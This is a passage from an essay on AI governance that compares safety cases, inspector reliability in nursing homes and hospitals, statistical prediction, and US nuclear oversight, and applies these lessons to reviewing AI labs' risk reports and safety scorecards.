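Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks bad practice is only part of the problem with safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that people who have to make such an argument will look for evidence that supports it. They will nearly always find some, because one can always argue that something is safe, as she says in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, her slides for engineers. She also points out that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work.

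Confirmation bias is the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of it. In a mailing-list discussion archived as *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), Peter Ladkin objected that people were using the term too loosely. It originally described a loop in which you believe something, act on it, experience the world as if it were true, and then believe it more strongly. Ladkin doubted that much of this applied to system safety. But the Nimrod aircraft seems to fit even the narrow definition. People believed it was safe and kept flying it, each safe landing made them more confident, and fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s did not alarm them.

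Peter Wilkinson, who was advising the U.S. Chemical Safety Board on its investigation of the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, wrote a reply to Leveson. Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review with the same title as her paper, makes four main points:

- Leveson claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates", but gave no source for this.
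- She relied heavily on the Nimrod, which was a badly flawed example.
- Her comparison with American nuclear submarines, which follow detailed rules, doesn't carry over to oil. One navy runs a few similar classes of submarine, while many companies run oil installations that differ in almost every respect.
- British and Australian regulators already deal with confirmation bias by challenging each safety case rigorously.

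Wilkinson had helped to develop the British offshore regime and was the main architect of Australia's regulator, so he was defending his own work. He is right that Leveson needed evidence for the claim about accident rates. But the British figures he cites can't show that accident rates fell when safety cases were introduced, because they begin several years later, in the late 1990s. His strongest point is about rigorous challenge, but that depends heavily on who does the challenging. The Nimrod's safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser.

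Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that there have been few rigorous studies of safety cases. He thinks she should have made more of a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically before. However, the review was of perceived benefits. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, goes further, claiming that major accidents in North Sea oil stopped after safety cases were introduced. But the Piper Alpha disaster led to other changes too, including new detailed rules, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

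Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reach a similar conclusion in *Safety Cases*, describing the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. All three work on safety cases at the University of York, which developed much of the method. The main study of whether safety cases work, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA, relied entirely on published literature and interviews. Accounts of successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes". Habli and colleagues add that very few other safety methods have better evidence behind them. They would therefore ask whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as strict and detailed standards, since time spent on a safety case can't be spent on something else.

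Habli and colleagues sketch a study that could help answer this. It would compare three ways of justifying the safety of aircraft software: a safety case with an explicit argument, a detailed hazard log, and the usual documents required by aviation software standards. Researchers would first assess how well each one helped engineers understand how software faults lead to accidents, then count the safety events caused by software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for ordinary wheel brakes but reduce accidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself, because autonomous taxiing is much less familiar. An AI model that works on its own for hours is more like the self-taxiing aircraft, so the result would matter to labs.

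Nobody seems to have run the study, and it would be expensive. A smaller experiment at an AI lab could cost much less. The organisers could plant ten errors, such as a safeguard that doesn't exist, in a copy of an old risk report. They would ask half the reviewers to decide whether the report was convincing and the other half to prove that the model was dangerous. If the second group found many more errors, that would support Leveson's objection and suggest a cheap remedy, which is to ask reviewers to argue that the model is dangerous.

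### Ways to game a written argument

Developers can mislead readers in several ways without writing anything false. The AI examples here show how this might happen, but none proves that a lab meant to deceive anyone.

One way to mislead is to **choose a convenient claim**. The review endorsed a list of common traps by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York. One trap is to claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer readers to a long hazard log for the details. This leaves out unidentified hazards, and the log may be much less reassuring than the claim. Anthropic's argument that its models couldn't fully automate AI research had a similar gap, since it didn't rule out a dangerous speed-up of that research. To avoid being misled this way, a reviewer can write down what would have to be true for the decision to be safe, and only then open the lab's report.

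A developer can also **leave out bad news**, as BAE did. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report omitted Anthropic's admission, in the private version, that its research might have more than doubled in speed, so the public had less reason to worry than METR did. It helps to ask a lab for its failed tests, unresolved hazards and staff objections, as well as its evidence that the model is safe.

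**Redaction** can have the same effect even when it is justified. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic can't tell whether the missing evidence would worry or reassure them. A reviewer who has seen that evidence can say, without revealing the details, whether the published version makes the risk look smaller than the full version does.

Labs usually **choose their own reviewers** and may pay them. QinetiQ worked for the project team whose safety case it was checking, and Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". Not paying reviewers removes only some of the pressure to be lenient, since a company can still withdraw access from an unpaid reviewer such as METR. A regulator could assign reviewers to labs, so that a reviewer who gave a harsh verdict wouldn't lose the next job.

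Finally, a developer can **use words that no event could contradict**. For example, if someone discovered severe hidden misalignment, which Anthropic claims is "very unlikely", the company could reply that an unlikely event had occurred. xAI can't break its commitment about shutting down dangerous systems either, because it has promised only that it "may" act and it decides which risks are "unjustifiable". The Nimrod's leak rate was much better in this respect because anybody with the maintenance records could have shown that it was wrong.

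### Would the defences have saved the Nimrod?

The most direct answer to confirmation bias is to **pay someone to refute the safety case**. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) suggests writing a "countercase", a second safety case which argues that the main claim is false. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes that developers look throughout the process for ways the system may be unsafe. Someone trying to prove that a Nimrod could catch fire would surely have started where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

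At an AI lab, the refuter should start while the company can still change its safeguards or delay the launch. *Assurance 2.0* warns that outside reviewers mostly arrive near the end, when, as Kelly notes, a redesign may cost too much. The developer then writes what Kelly calls an "apologetic" safety case, explaining why a known problem is acceptable. But a determined critic can always find another doubt, and excessive caution can lead to the rejection of good systems, so the refuter should argue against the release and somebody else should make the decision.

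**Independent access to the evidence** matters even more, because a refuter who had only the documents might still have believed that the Nimrod had a fire suppression system. Anyone who looked inside the compartment would have seen that it had none. At a lab, independent access means sending test requests to a filter, reading its logs and talking to the people who maintain it. Reviewers who have only a huge document can end up judging how well it is presented, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns about safety cases that run to hundreds of pages.

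Spot checks make such documents easier to review. Suppose a risk report contains 100 factual statements, five of them false. A reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one false statement, and one is enough to justify a much closer look. The reviewer should also check every statement the main claim depends on, because a random sample could easily miss the only important one.

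**Published dissent** would have helped much less. Haddon-Cave found that the ministry's culture rewarded conformity over awkward questions, so a protected way to object might have encouraged somebody to speak up. But the QinetiQ staff who approved BAE's reports hadn't read them, so they had no objections to publish. Dissent is a better defence when people know about a problem and their managers want to keep it quiet. Labs could print the unresolved objections of staff and reviewers in the risk report, ideally before the release, so that the decision-makers have to answer them.

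The last defence is to **make claims that later events can contradict**. "Our filter protects against misuse" is too vague. A lab could instead write that its filter will screen at least 99.9% of requests every day and that staff will discover any gap within 24 hours. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in a misuse classifier would have contradicted the 24-hour claim on the second day.

Someone still has to check the claims against the evidence. For years, the RAF's records contradicted the leak rate claimed for the Nimrod, but nobody compared the two. For each important claim, a lab should name the event that would contradict it, the person who will watch for that event, and what the company will do if it happens. A lab can't do this directly for the claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe, because the contradicting event would be the catastrophe itself. It has to do this for the smaller claims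 that support it, such as those about filters, alerts and test results, which fail often enough for people to learn from them.

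## Whether assessors agree, and whether their verdicts predict safety

People who design assessments usually assume that precise items give more consistent verdicts than broad questions. Two inspectors should agree on whether a thermometer shows 60 degrees, but they might disagree about whether a nursing home feels like home. By the same reasoning, a checklist for judging AI labs seems more dependable than a panel of experts.

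Few people have tested this on real inspectors. The studies are expensive, and regulators worry that defence lawyers would use the results against them. Much of the best evidence comes from nursing homes.

### Thirty-one standards and a thousand rules

In 1987 Australia began inspecting nursing homes against 31 broad standards, which included respecting residents' dignity and providing a "homelike environment". Most American inspectors had over a thousand federal and state rules to check. John and Valerie Braithwaite of the Australian National University expected the Australian standards to be hopelessly unreliable, and were embarrassed to describe them to American regulators. They explain why they changed their minds in *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995).

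Their team compared government inspectors with an independent rater at 50 homes in two Australian states. The rater, an experienced nurse, visited at the same time as the two or three inspectors, but the researchers did not let the two sides discuss the standards. Each side rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". After rating, the two sides compared their ratings, argued about the differences and changed any they now thought were wrong.

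The researchers added up each home's ratings to get a total score. The reliability coefficient between the two sides' totals was 0.93 before they talked and 0.96 afterwards, where 1 is perfect. The two sides also mostly agreed on the vague standards, giving the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes before talking and 94% afterwards.

American studies, in which two teams inspected the same homes, found much less agreement:

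| Study | Homes | Gap between visits | Violations that both teams cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 1982 | 20 | About 30 days | 8% |
| New York and Massachusetts, 1985 | 13 | None | 58% |
| Tennessee, 1987 | 21 | One day | 25% of those the first team cited |

### How more rules can mean less agreement

Braithwaite and Braithwaite call this a reliability paradox, because trying to make each part of a rulebook more reliable can make the whole inspection less reliable. They base their explanation on more than 100 inspections they watched in the two countries. American inspectors couldn't check a thousand rules in one visit, so which ones they checked depended on their training and habits. A team with a pharmacist found pharmacy violations. One team in Chicago thought a home's dietary problems were too serious to examine in the time available, so it marked the dietary rules as met and left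 them for a dietician, who found many violations two weeks later.

Inspectors also tended to decide that something was wrong first and look for a rule afterwards. They could cite the same problem as three violations, one or none, depending on how hard they searched and how severe they wanted to be. Legislators had written detailed rules to limit inspectors' discretion, but the long list of rules increased it.

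An Australian team could discuss all 31 standards one at a time, listing the good and bad evidence for each. If it didn't have enough evidence on a standard, it had to get more. It also had to explain every rating to the home's managers, including the favourable ones, whereas American teams explained only the violations.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite also blame disagreement between inspectors on detailed instructions for gathering evidence. In New York, inspectors were instructed to judge from a patient's chart whether a pressure sore was healing. One inspector watched the care itself and found that the sore was getting worse. The evaluators attributed the resulting disagreement to this inspector doing more than the instructions required. Until 1990, American inspectors had to examine a random sample of residents. Some secretly added residents who seemed neglected, while others followed the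 procedure and left them out, so two teams could reach different verdicts.

Australian inspectors relied heavily on what residents told them. This can help inspectors reach the same verdict, because two inspectors who disagree about what counts as nice food can still agree on whether the residents like it.

An assessor with two weeks to check 300 items at an AI lab would have much the same trouble as the American inspectors. SaferAI's 65 criteria are less prone to this problem because they apply to one published document, so a marker has time to look for every item.

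### Other reasons for the gap

The raw figures from the two countries aren't comparable, because the American ones count only violations, while the Australian ones also count agreement that a standard was met. Suppose one team cites violations of 20 out of 500 rules and a second team cites 40, with five in common. As in Tennessee, the second team has confirmed only 25% of the first team's violations. Yet the two teams agree on 450 of the 500 rules, or 90%, which is slightly higher than the Australian figure for "homelike environment".

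That 90% is barely better than chance, though, because two teams citing rules at random at these rates would agree on about 89%. Researchers often correct for this with a scale on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The imaginary American teams would score only 0.12. In the Australian sample, the average home met 18 of the 31 standards, or 58%. Two people guessing at that rate would agree only 51% of the time on a standard that 58% of homes met, so real agreement of 88% would score about 0.75. The Australian advantage therefore looks real.

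Timing probably explains part of the gap. The best American result came from the study in which both teams visited at the same time, as they did in Australia. In the other two studies, the homes could have changed between visits. But managers normally fix problems after an inspection, which should have left fewer violations for the second team to find, and in both studies the second team found more.

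Two inspectors can also notice the same problem but cite different rules for it, which is easy to do when there are 500 rules to choose from. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept this point but count it as a fault of long rulebooks, because the consequences for a nursing home may depend on which rule is cited. The choice of rule matters less to a regulator who only wants to know whether the home is dangerous.

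The Australians' shared understanding didn't come from the standards alone. Among the directors of nursing who run the country's homes, 93% had attended a course on the standards. The study also compared raters only within the same state, and the Braithwaites suspect that inspectors from different states would have disagreed much more. A regulator might well get vague verdicts if it copied the standards' vague wording without the training and discussion.

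One American result helps to separate the effect of the list's length from that of differences between the countries. In Wisconsin, teams of two professionals rated nursing homes on 11 criteria and reached a reliability of 0.78, while the number of violations that government inspectors cited was almost unrelated to these ratings. Precise items can work well too, since Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, note that American nurses are highly consistent when they fill in structured assessments of residents, even though inspectors at the same homes aren't. The inconsistency seems to come more from having far too many items for the time available than from precision itself.

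The most important objection is that the Australians may have agreed because they didn't look very hard. American inspectors watched staff giving out medicines and often found errors in 10% or more of cases. Australian inspectors consistently missed such errors. Two Australian teams could both ask how a home looked after residents' money, hear a sensible answer and give the home a good rating. If one team audited the accounts and found theft, agreement would fall because that team had judged the home correctly. In the same way, two reviewers may agree that an AI lab monitors its safeguards well because both have read the same policy, while a third who reads the logs may disagree.

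The original report, *The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services* (Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1991), describes the support for validity as coming from "limited tests". In one test, directors of nursing rated their own homes, and their total scores correlated at 0.88 with the inspectors'. This correlation suggests that both groups understood the standards the same way, but a problem that neither group noticed wouldn't have affected it.

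### What 286 English inspectors agreed on

In 2013 the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, began replacing a detailed checklist for hospitals with expert judgment under broad standards. Large teams of clinicians, managers, patient representatives and CQC staff rated services as Inadequate, Requires Improvement, Good or Outstanding in five domains: safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness and leadership.

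Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, gave 286 of these inspectors ten short extracts from earlier inspection reports and asked them which domain each extract belonged to and what rating it deserved. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alpha also gives less weight to confusing Good with Outstanding than to confusing Good with Inadequate.

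| | Individual inspectors | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Domain | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Inspectors agreed fairly well about how good the care was, but much less about which kind of quality a piece of evidence concerned. For example, they could count poor translation services as unresponsive care or as unsafe care. Similarly, an AI lab that doesn't publish its test results could lose marks for risk assessment or for information sharing. If the assessor publishes a separate grade for each domain, reviewers need rules for which domain such evidence counts toward.

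Agreement also varied widely between extracts, which the averages don't show. On one extract, 93% of inspectors chose Good. On another, 51% chose Requires Improvement and 48% chose Good, so a hospital's rating would have depended on which inspector assessed it.

The researchers simulated the groups of five by combining individual inspectors' answers, mostly by majority vote. This improves agreement only when most inspectors lean the same way. If 75% of inspectors would choose Good and the rest Requires Improvement, two individuals would agree 62.5% of the time, and two groups of five about 81% of the time. On the extract that split inspectors almost evenly, two groups would still disagree about half the time. Adding inspectors can't settle a question that the instructions leave open, such as how much credit a new manager deserves for improvements that haven't worked yet.

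Real discussion might settle disagreements between assessors, but the evidence on this comes from observation and interviews. In some meetings, inspectors persuaded each other with good reasons. Other meetings ran out of time or left people disagreeing more than before. One team argued about a department with three "never events" (serious mistakes that should never happen) in six months. A junior doctor couldn't see how anyone could call it good, while two senior colleagues admired what it had done to prevent more. Reviewers would have the same argument about an AI lab that discloses a serious failure and responds well to it.

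Boyd and colleagues found that mixing professions made little difference to reliability, and that more experienced inspectors sometimes agreed less. Their study covers only how people interpret the same written evidence. Agreement on a real hospital visit could be lower, because assessors may also collect different information. In the Australian study, about half of the disagreements arose because the two sides had done so.

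*Regulation of long-term care for older persons* (Pot, Kok and colleagues, 2023), a review of 31 studies, describes Dutch research on two ways to improve agreement among nursing home inspectors. In a randomised trial, changing the inspection form made no difference. Agreement and validity improved after inspectors met to reach a common understanding, but this was a simple before-and-after comparison. The Dutch researchers also calculated that using more inspectors would help. Only five of the 31 studies examined the reliability or validity of inspectors' judgments.

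A quicker way to improve agreement is to remove the items that cause disagreement. In a British study of 48 residential homes that Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe, two inspections four weeks apart had a reliability of 0.38. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers kept only the items that inspectors rated consistently. But the discarded items may be the ones that matter most. Reviewers of an AI lab would agree much more easily on whether it has a safety committee than on whether its executives listen to the committee.

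### A tool for finding bad hospitals

The CQC also wanted to use statistics to decide which hospitals to inspect first. Its Intelligent Monitoring tool combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and reports from whistleblowers. A hospital trust got 0 points on an indicator if there was no evidence of risk, 1 for a risk and 2 for an elevated risk. The tool added up the points, divided the total by the maximum possible, and placed the trust in one of six risk bands.

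Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared these scores with the results of the next inspection in 103 cases. They counted the three highest bands as high risk:

| Tool's prediction | Later rated Good or Outstanding | Later rated Requires Improvement or Inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11 | 39 |
| Low risk | 10 | 43 |

Inspectors gave a poor rating to 78% of the high-risk trusts and 81% of the low-risk ones, so the tool did not help tell them apart.

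The tool may have done somewhat better at finding the very worst trusts. Of the 27 in the highest band, six (22%) turned out to be Inadequate, compared with seven of the other 76 (9%). But it missed more than half of the Inadequate trusts, and there were only 13 of them, so the difference could be due to chance. The tool's accuracy was 73%, whereas predicting "not Inadequate" for every trust would have been right 87% of the time. The same comparison is useful for any accuracy figure about a rare event.

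The tool gave all its indicators equal weight. In *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019) tested whether different weights would predict ratings better. They took 57 indicators with complete data for 120 trusts, fitted a model to the half that the CQC had inspected first, and used it to predict the ratings of the rest. The model gave the correct rating for every trust in the first half but for only 24% of those in the second, about what chance would give.

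This is overfitting. A model with 57 weights and only about 60 trusts to learn from can match almost any set of results, including the chance variation in them. When the researchers fitted a model to all 120 trusts, some of its weights even linked higher risk on an indicator to a better rating. Overfitting would be far worse for an AI scorecard with 65 criteria and a dozen companies if anyone tried to calculate its weights from results.

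Both studies tested numbers against inspectors' verdicts, not against harm to patients, so when the tool and the inspectors disagree, either could be wrong. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that they may disagree because averages for a whole trust hide one bad ward, because inspectors' ratings are unreliable, or because the tool and the inspectors were judging different things. English inspectors agreed fairly well on ratings, which makes it less likely that unreliable ratings explain everything, but inspectors can agree and still be wrong. Finding out which method gives better warnings would require comparing both with avoidable deaths and injuries in later years.

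The CQC has since replaced the tool with one based on a closer study of which indicators were associated with poor ratings, according to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*. Other kinds of data may work better. LSE's *Predicting inspection outcomes* reports that patients' combined views can identify poor hospital care. But *Evidence on what works in regulating health and social care* (Fenney, Baylis and colleagues, 2025), a review of research from several sectors that the CQC commissioned, found that regulators still struggle to identify risk with data models because the data has large gaps and much of it is only suggestive.

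### When formulas beat experts

A large body of research suggests that formulas are better than experts, despite the failure of the CQC's tool.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared expert judgment with fixed formulas for combining evidence. Both were used to predict outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all the studies, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

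In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis of 136 studies, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on how the researchers counted, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in only 6% to 16%, and the two performed about equally in the rest. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included interviews, which is a reason to worry about judging an AI lab by talking to its staff.

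People often judge the same case differently on different days and are easily swayed by a vivid detail, while a formula always gives the same answer for the same evidence. But the studies comparing people with formulas mostly tested individuals relying on their own judgment, so they don't show that a formula would beat a panel that follows a set procedure and has to defend its reasons. A formula can also use expert judgments as inputs, such as a nurse's rating of a wound, just as it uses a blood test.

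Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the expert learns that the professor has just broken a leg, the expert should ignore the prediction. Such facts are too rare to be built into a formula. An AI example might be a lab's head of safety resigning this morning and accusing the company of hiding test results. But experts tend to see exceptions where there are none, so they should record when they overrule a formula and how often they turn out to be right.

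### What a formula would need from AI labs

Formulas usually get their advantage from many past cases with known outcomes. Those cases must resemble the new ones, and the outcomes must be something other than another expert's opinion.

There are too few AI catastrophes on record to build a formula that predicts them from indicators. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten events for each indicator in a statistical model, so a formula with five indicators would need about 50 catastrophes. AI models also change so quickly that a lab's record from three years ago may be a poor guide to its current risks.

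Equal weights partly solve this problem. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that formulas can beat experts even without the best weights, as long as someone has chosen the right indicators and knows whether a high or low value of each is better. But the CQC's tool also used equal weights, and its indicators looked sensible. It took more than 100 inspections to find out that the tool didn't predict their results, and nobody could find out in time whether a similar tool predicted AI catastrophes.

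Routine incidents are much more promising because labs have plenty of these smaller failures, such as filters that stop working, alerts that nobody reads and tests that finish after a launch. Suppose several labs shared records on 400 safeguards, 40 of which had failed in the past year. By the same rule of thumb, that would support a formula with four indicators, which might be the time since the last check, the number of recent software changes, whether a named person is responsible, and whether the safeguard has failed before. The labs should fit the formula to one year's records and test it on the next year's, because a formula can look perfect on the data that produced it.

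Inspectors could use a formula like this to find the safeguards most likely to fail, but it wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe. Injury rates at BP had the same limit, and so does the link between high maturity levels and fewer software defects. To infer that risk, an assessor would need to argue separately that the routine failures share causes with the severe ones. For example, if a lab repeatedly takes weeks to notice that a filter has stopped working, it would probably also be slow to notice when its most important filter fails.

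### How well do graders of AI labs agree?

The two scorers on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index agreed on 89% of their yes-or-no decisions before discussing them. Developers scored about 41% on average, and two people saying yes at that rate would agree by chance about 52% of the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore about 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to that of English inspectors on individual ratings. But the index scores disclosure, which is much easier to judge than how well a company manages risk.

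For those harder judgments, nobody seems to have published a measure of agreement. The Future of Life Institute has the data to calculate one for its AI Safety Index, and could publish it without revealing who gave each confidential grade. At SaferAI, the researchers who checked the marks for consistency had already seen the first marker's scores, which tends to make people agree. Two markers separately scoring even a few of the 65 criteria would give much better evidence of whether markers agree.

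Comparing the rankings of different scorecards doesn't test whether assessors agree, because the scorecards measure different things. No one has shown that labs with better grades have fewer incidents.

### A study with 24 graders and 12 labs

An outside body could measure agreement among assessors in a few months. It would prepare 48 short packs of evidence, four for each of nine real labs and three invented ones. Each lab's packs would include one each on tests for dangerous abilities, the monitoring of safeguards, the reporting of incidents and decisions to stop a release. Six of the 12 packs for invented labs would contain a serious fault, such as a log showing that safety tests finished after the launch.

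The organisers would recruit 24 graders with relevant experience and no financial ties to the labs, and split them at random. Twelve would use a checklist of precise items, and the other 12 would answer a few broad questions in writing. Each grader would then give every pack a grade from A to F. At half an hour per pack, the grading would take each person 24 hours.

Each set of 12 would then form four panels of three, which would discuss the packs and grade them again without talking to the other panels. The organisers would calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the individuals and for the panels. Panels will probably agree more than individuals because they contain more people, so the organisers should also compare each panel's agreed grades with the plain average of its members' earlier ones to see whether discussion adds anything. The English study couldn't separate the effect of discussion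 from that of group size, because its groups never met.

Extra money would be better spent on more packs than on more graders. Boyd and colleagues had 286 inspectors but only ten extracts, so they could say only that the true alpha for groups of five inspectors rating care probably lay between 0.57 and 0.95. Packs about the same lab aren't fully independent, so 48 packs give less information than 48 separate labs would, but there aren't 48 frontier labs to study.

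The planted faults would provide a limited test of validity. With 12 graders and six faults, each method would have 72 chances to catch a fault. If the checklist produced more agreement but the written answers caught more faults, a regulator would know that choosing the checklist meant missing more faults in exchange for more agreement. The six invented packs without a fault would show how often graders raise false alarms.

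Testing whether two teams would find the same evidence inside a lab would require more than written packs. At least one lab would have to let two teams visit at the same time and work separately, as the Australian nursing homes did.

The graders could also predict, for each of the nine real labs, how likely each of ten events is in the coming year, such as the lab publishing its safety results before its next major release, or disclosing a gap of more than a week in a safeguard. After a year, the organisers would have 90 outcomes to check. They should compare the graders' predictions with the simple assumption that each lab will do whatever it did the year before. If the graders are no more accurate, there is little reason to trust their predictions about rarer and more serious events.

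## Oversight systems that use indicators and expert judgment together

Regulators in other fields seldom rely on indicators or experts alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has combined the two since 2000. Its records include one case where an indicator led to a useful inspection and another where a reactor's ratings were all good even though it had an undetected hole.

### How the NRC turns evidence into action

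The NRC's system is called the Reactor Oversight Process. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC used to rate each reactor about once every two years and often did little except observe the bad ones. It now rates each one every three months and has set responses to poor results.

Plants send the NRC a set of performance indicators each quarter, such as the number of emergency shutdowns. NRC inspectors, two of whom are based at each plant, look for problems directly, and the agency grades what they find by its importance for safety. Indicators and findings share four colours: green, white, yellow and red, from least to most serious. A table called the Action Matrix then sets the response. This is a shortened version from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026):

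| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green, apart from any white findings that the plant identified itself | Routine inspections only |
| 2 | One or more other whites | An extra inspection of the causes and the plant's response |
| 3 | One yellow | A broader extra inspection, and a meeting with the NRC's regional head |
| 4 | Two or more yellows, or one red | A much wider inspection that covers safety culture, and a letter recording what the company must do |
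| 5 | The NRC no longer trusts the company to run the plant safely | A shutdown order |

The matrix doesn't average anything, so twenty green indicators can't make up for one red finding. Counts and colours determine a plant's column, except for Column 5, where senior officials have to decide that they have lost confidence in the company.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains where the thresholds came from. The NRC generally set the line between green and white so that about 95% of plants would be green. Where it had a suitable risk model, it put the line between white and yellow at the value that would raise the yearly chance of reactor core damage by 1 in 100,000, and the line between yellow and red at the value that would raise it by 1 in 10,000.

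Other thresholds are less well justified. One indicator is the share of key tasks that staff get right in emergency drills, such as warning the local authorities in time. The NRC estimated that plants had succeeded in 96% of 1,410 past attempts. It subtracted a "standard deviation" of 9.7 points, got about 87%, and rounded this up to a threshold of 90%. The NRC concedes that this method may not be mathematically rigorous. It expected about 120 attempts per plant over the two years that the indicator covers. If the attempts are independent, an average plant's success rate would have a standard deviation of only about 1.7 points, which puts the threshold nearly four standard deviations below the average. A plant could therefore be clearly worse than average and stay green. The calculation doesn't justify the 90% threshold, though the experts who agreed on it may still have chosen a sensible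 standard.

### Four shutdowns at Watts Bar

A scram is a sudden shutdown of a reactor. The NRC counts the unplanned ones over the past four quarters and adjusts for how long the reactor was running:

scram rate = unplanned scrams × 7,000 ÷ hours of operation

The 7,000 hours represent a year at 80% of full output. The indicator turns white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25.

Unit 2 of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee had four scrams, in June and August 2023 and in January and March 2024. The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant*, a report on the inspection that followed, gives 8,029 hours of operation. The rate was therefore about 3.5 scrams per 7,000 hours, and the indicator turned white in April 2024. Without the March scram, the rate would have been 2.6, which is green. The unit would have needed seven scrams to reach yellow and 29 to reach red.

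The indicator was green again the next quarter because the June 2023 scram was by then too old to count. But a plant must still be inspected after its indicator returns to green, so the NRC opened a "parallel" white finding, which kept the plant in column 2 until three inspectors had spent four days there in December 2024.

The inspectors reviewed the company's investigation and agreed with it. Damaged cable insulation had caused two of the scrams and an earlier one in 2018. A control system had closed a valve for reasons nobody could reproduce, and a worker had set off another system by mistake. The company concluded that the plant's leaders had been "narrowly focused and overconfident" and so had let problems recur.

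Although a scram count can't measure overconfidence, in this case it led people to look for the cause before the problem had become very dangerous. None of the four scrams had safety consequences, and the NRC estimated that together they raised the plant's baseline risk by less than 1 in 2 million.

However, nearly eight months passed between the white rating and the end of the inspection. In that time, an AI lab might have replaced the model that caused concern.

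Counting scrams could also discourage an operator from shutting down a reactor by hand when that would be wise. Industry representatives raised this problem, and the NRC tested a replacement indicator for six months. The NRC kept the original because the replacement would probably have missed some scrams. An assessor who counts how often an AI lab delays a launch for safety reasons should expect a similar objection, since a delay can reflect good judgment.

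### Green ratings at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of its reactor. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel over several years. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick remained there, and it had begun to bulge and crack. Congress's audit office called this the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

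GAO's audit report *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had received only green ratings from the start of the new process in April 2000 until the discovery. One of the indicators measures coolant leaks, but it covers only "identified" leakage, where the company knows the source, and the leak in the lid was unidentified.

Including unidentified leaks wouldn't have helped either. The leakage indicator turns white at 50% of the legal limit, and the limit for unidentified leakage was 1 gallon per minute. After FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, the plant was leaking 0.15 to 0.25 gallons per minute, at most 25% of the limit. Before mid-1998, it had leaked about 0.06 gallons per minute or less. An indicator that compared the plant with its own past would have shown leakage at 2.5 to 4 times the old rate, which might have led someone to look for the cause.

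The experts didn't do any better. NRC inspectors at the plant knew that staff kept having to clean boric acid off the air coolers, which they did 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Boric acid had also clogged the filters of the radiation monitors hundreds of times. A FirstEnergy official said that during a shutdown in 2000 he showed one inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember the photographs, but said they wouldn't have worried him at the time. The inspectors didn't know what these signs could mean and assumed that the company would deal with them.

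The good ratings made this failure worse. The NRC paid less attention to plants it considered good performers, and the regional office was sending its limited staff to plants with known problems. The new process also restricted inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. The leak was below the legal limit, a threshold intended for an indicator, so inspectors stopped discussing it in their reports.

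The NRC had some warning that its indicators might not work well for a plant like Davis-Besse. Before adopting them, it tested them on 17 plants it had already judged by other means. The indicators generally separated poor plants from superior ones but were less good at identifying average ones, and Davis-Besse was one of the plants the NRC had classed as average.

After the discovery, the NRC gave the corrosion a red rating, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The rating was correct but came too late to serve as a warning. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

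### Stricter on culture, lighter on inspections

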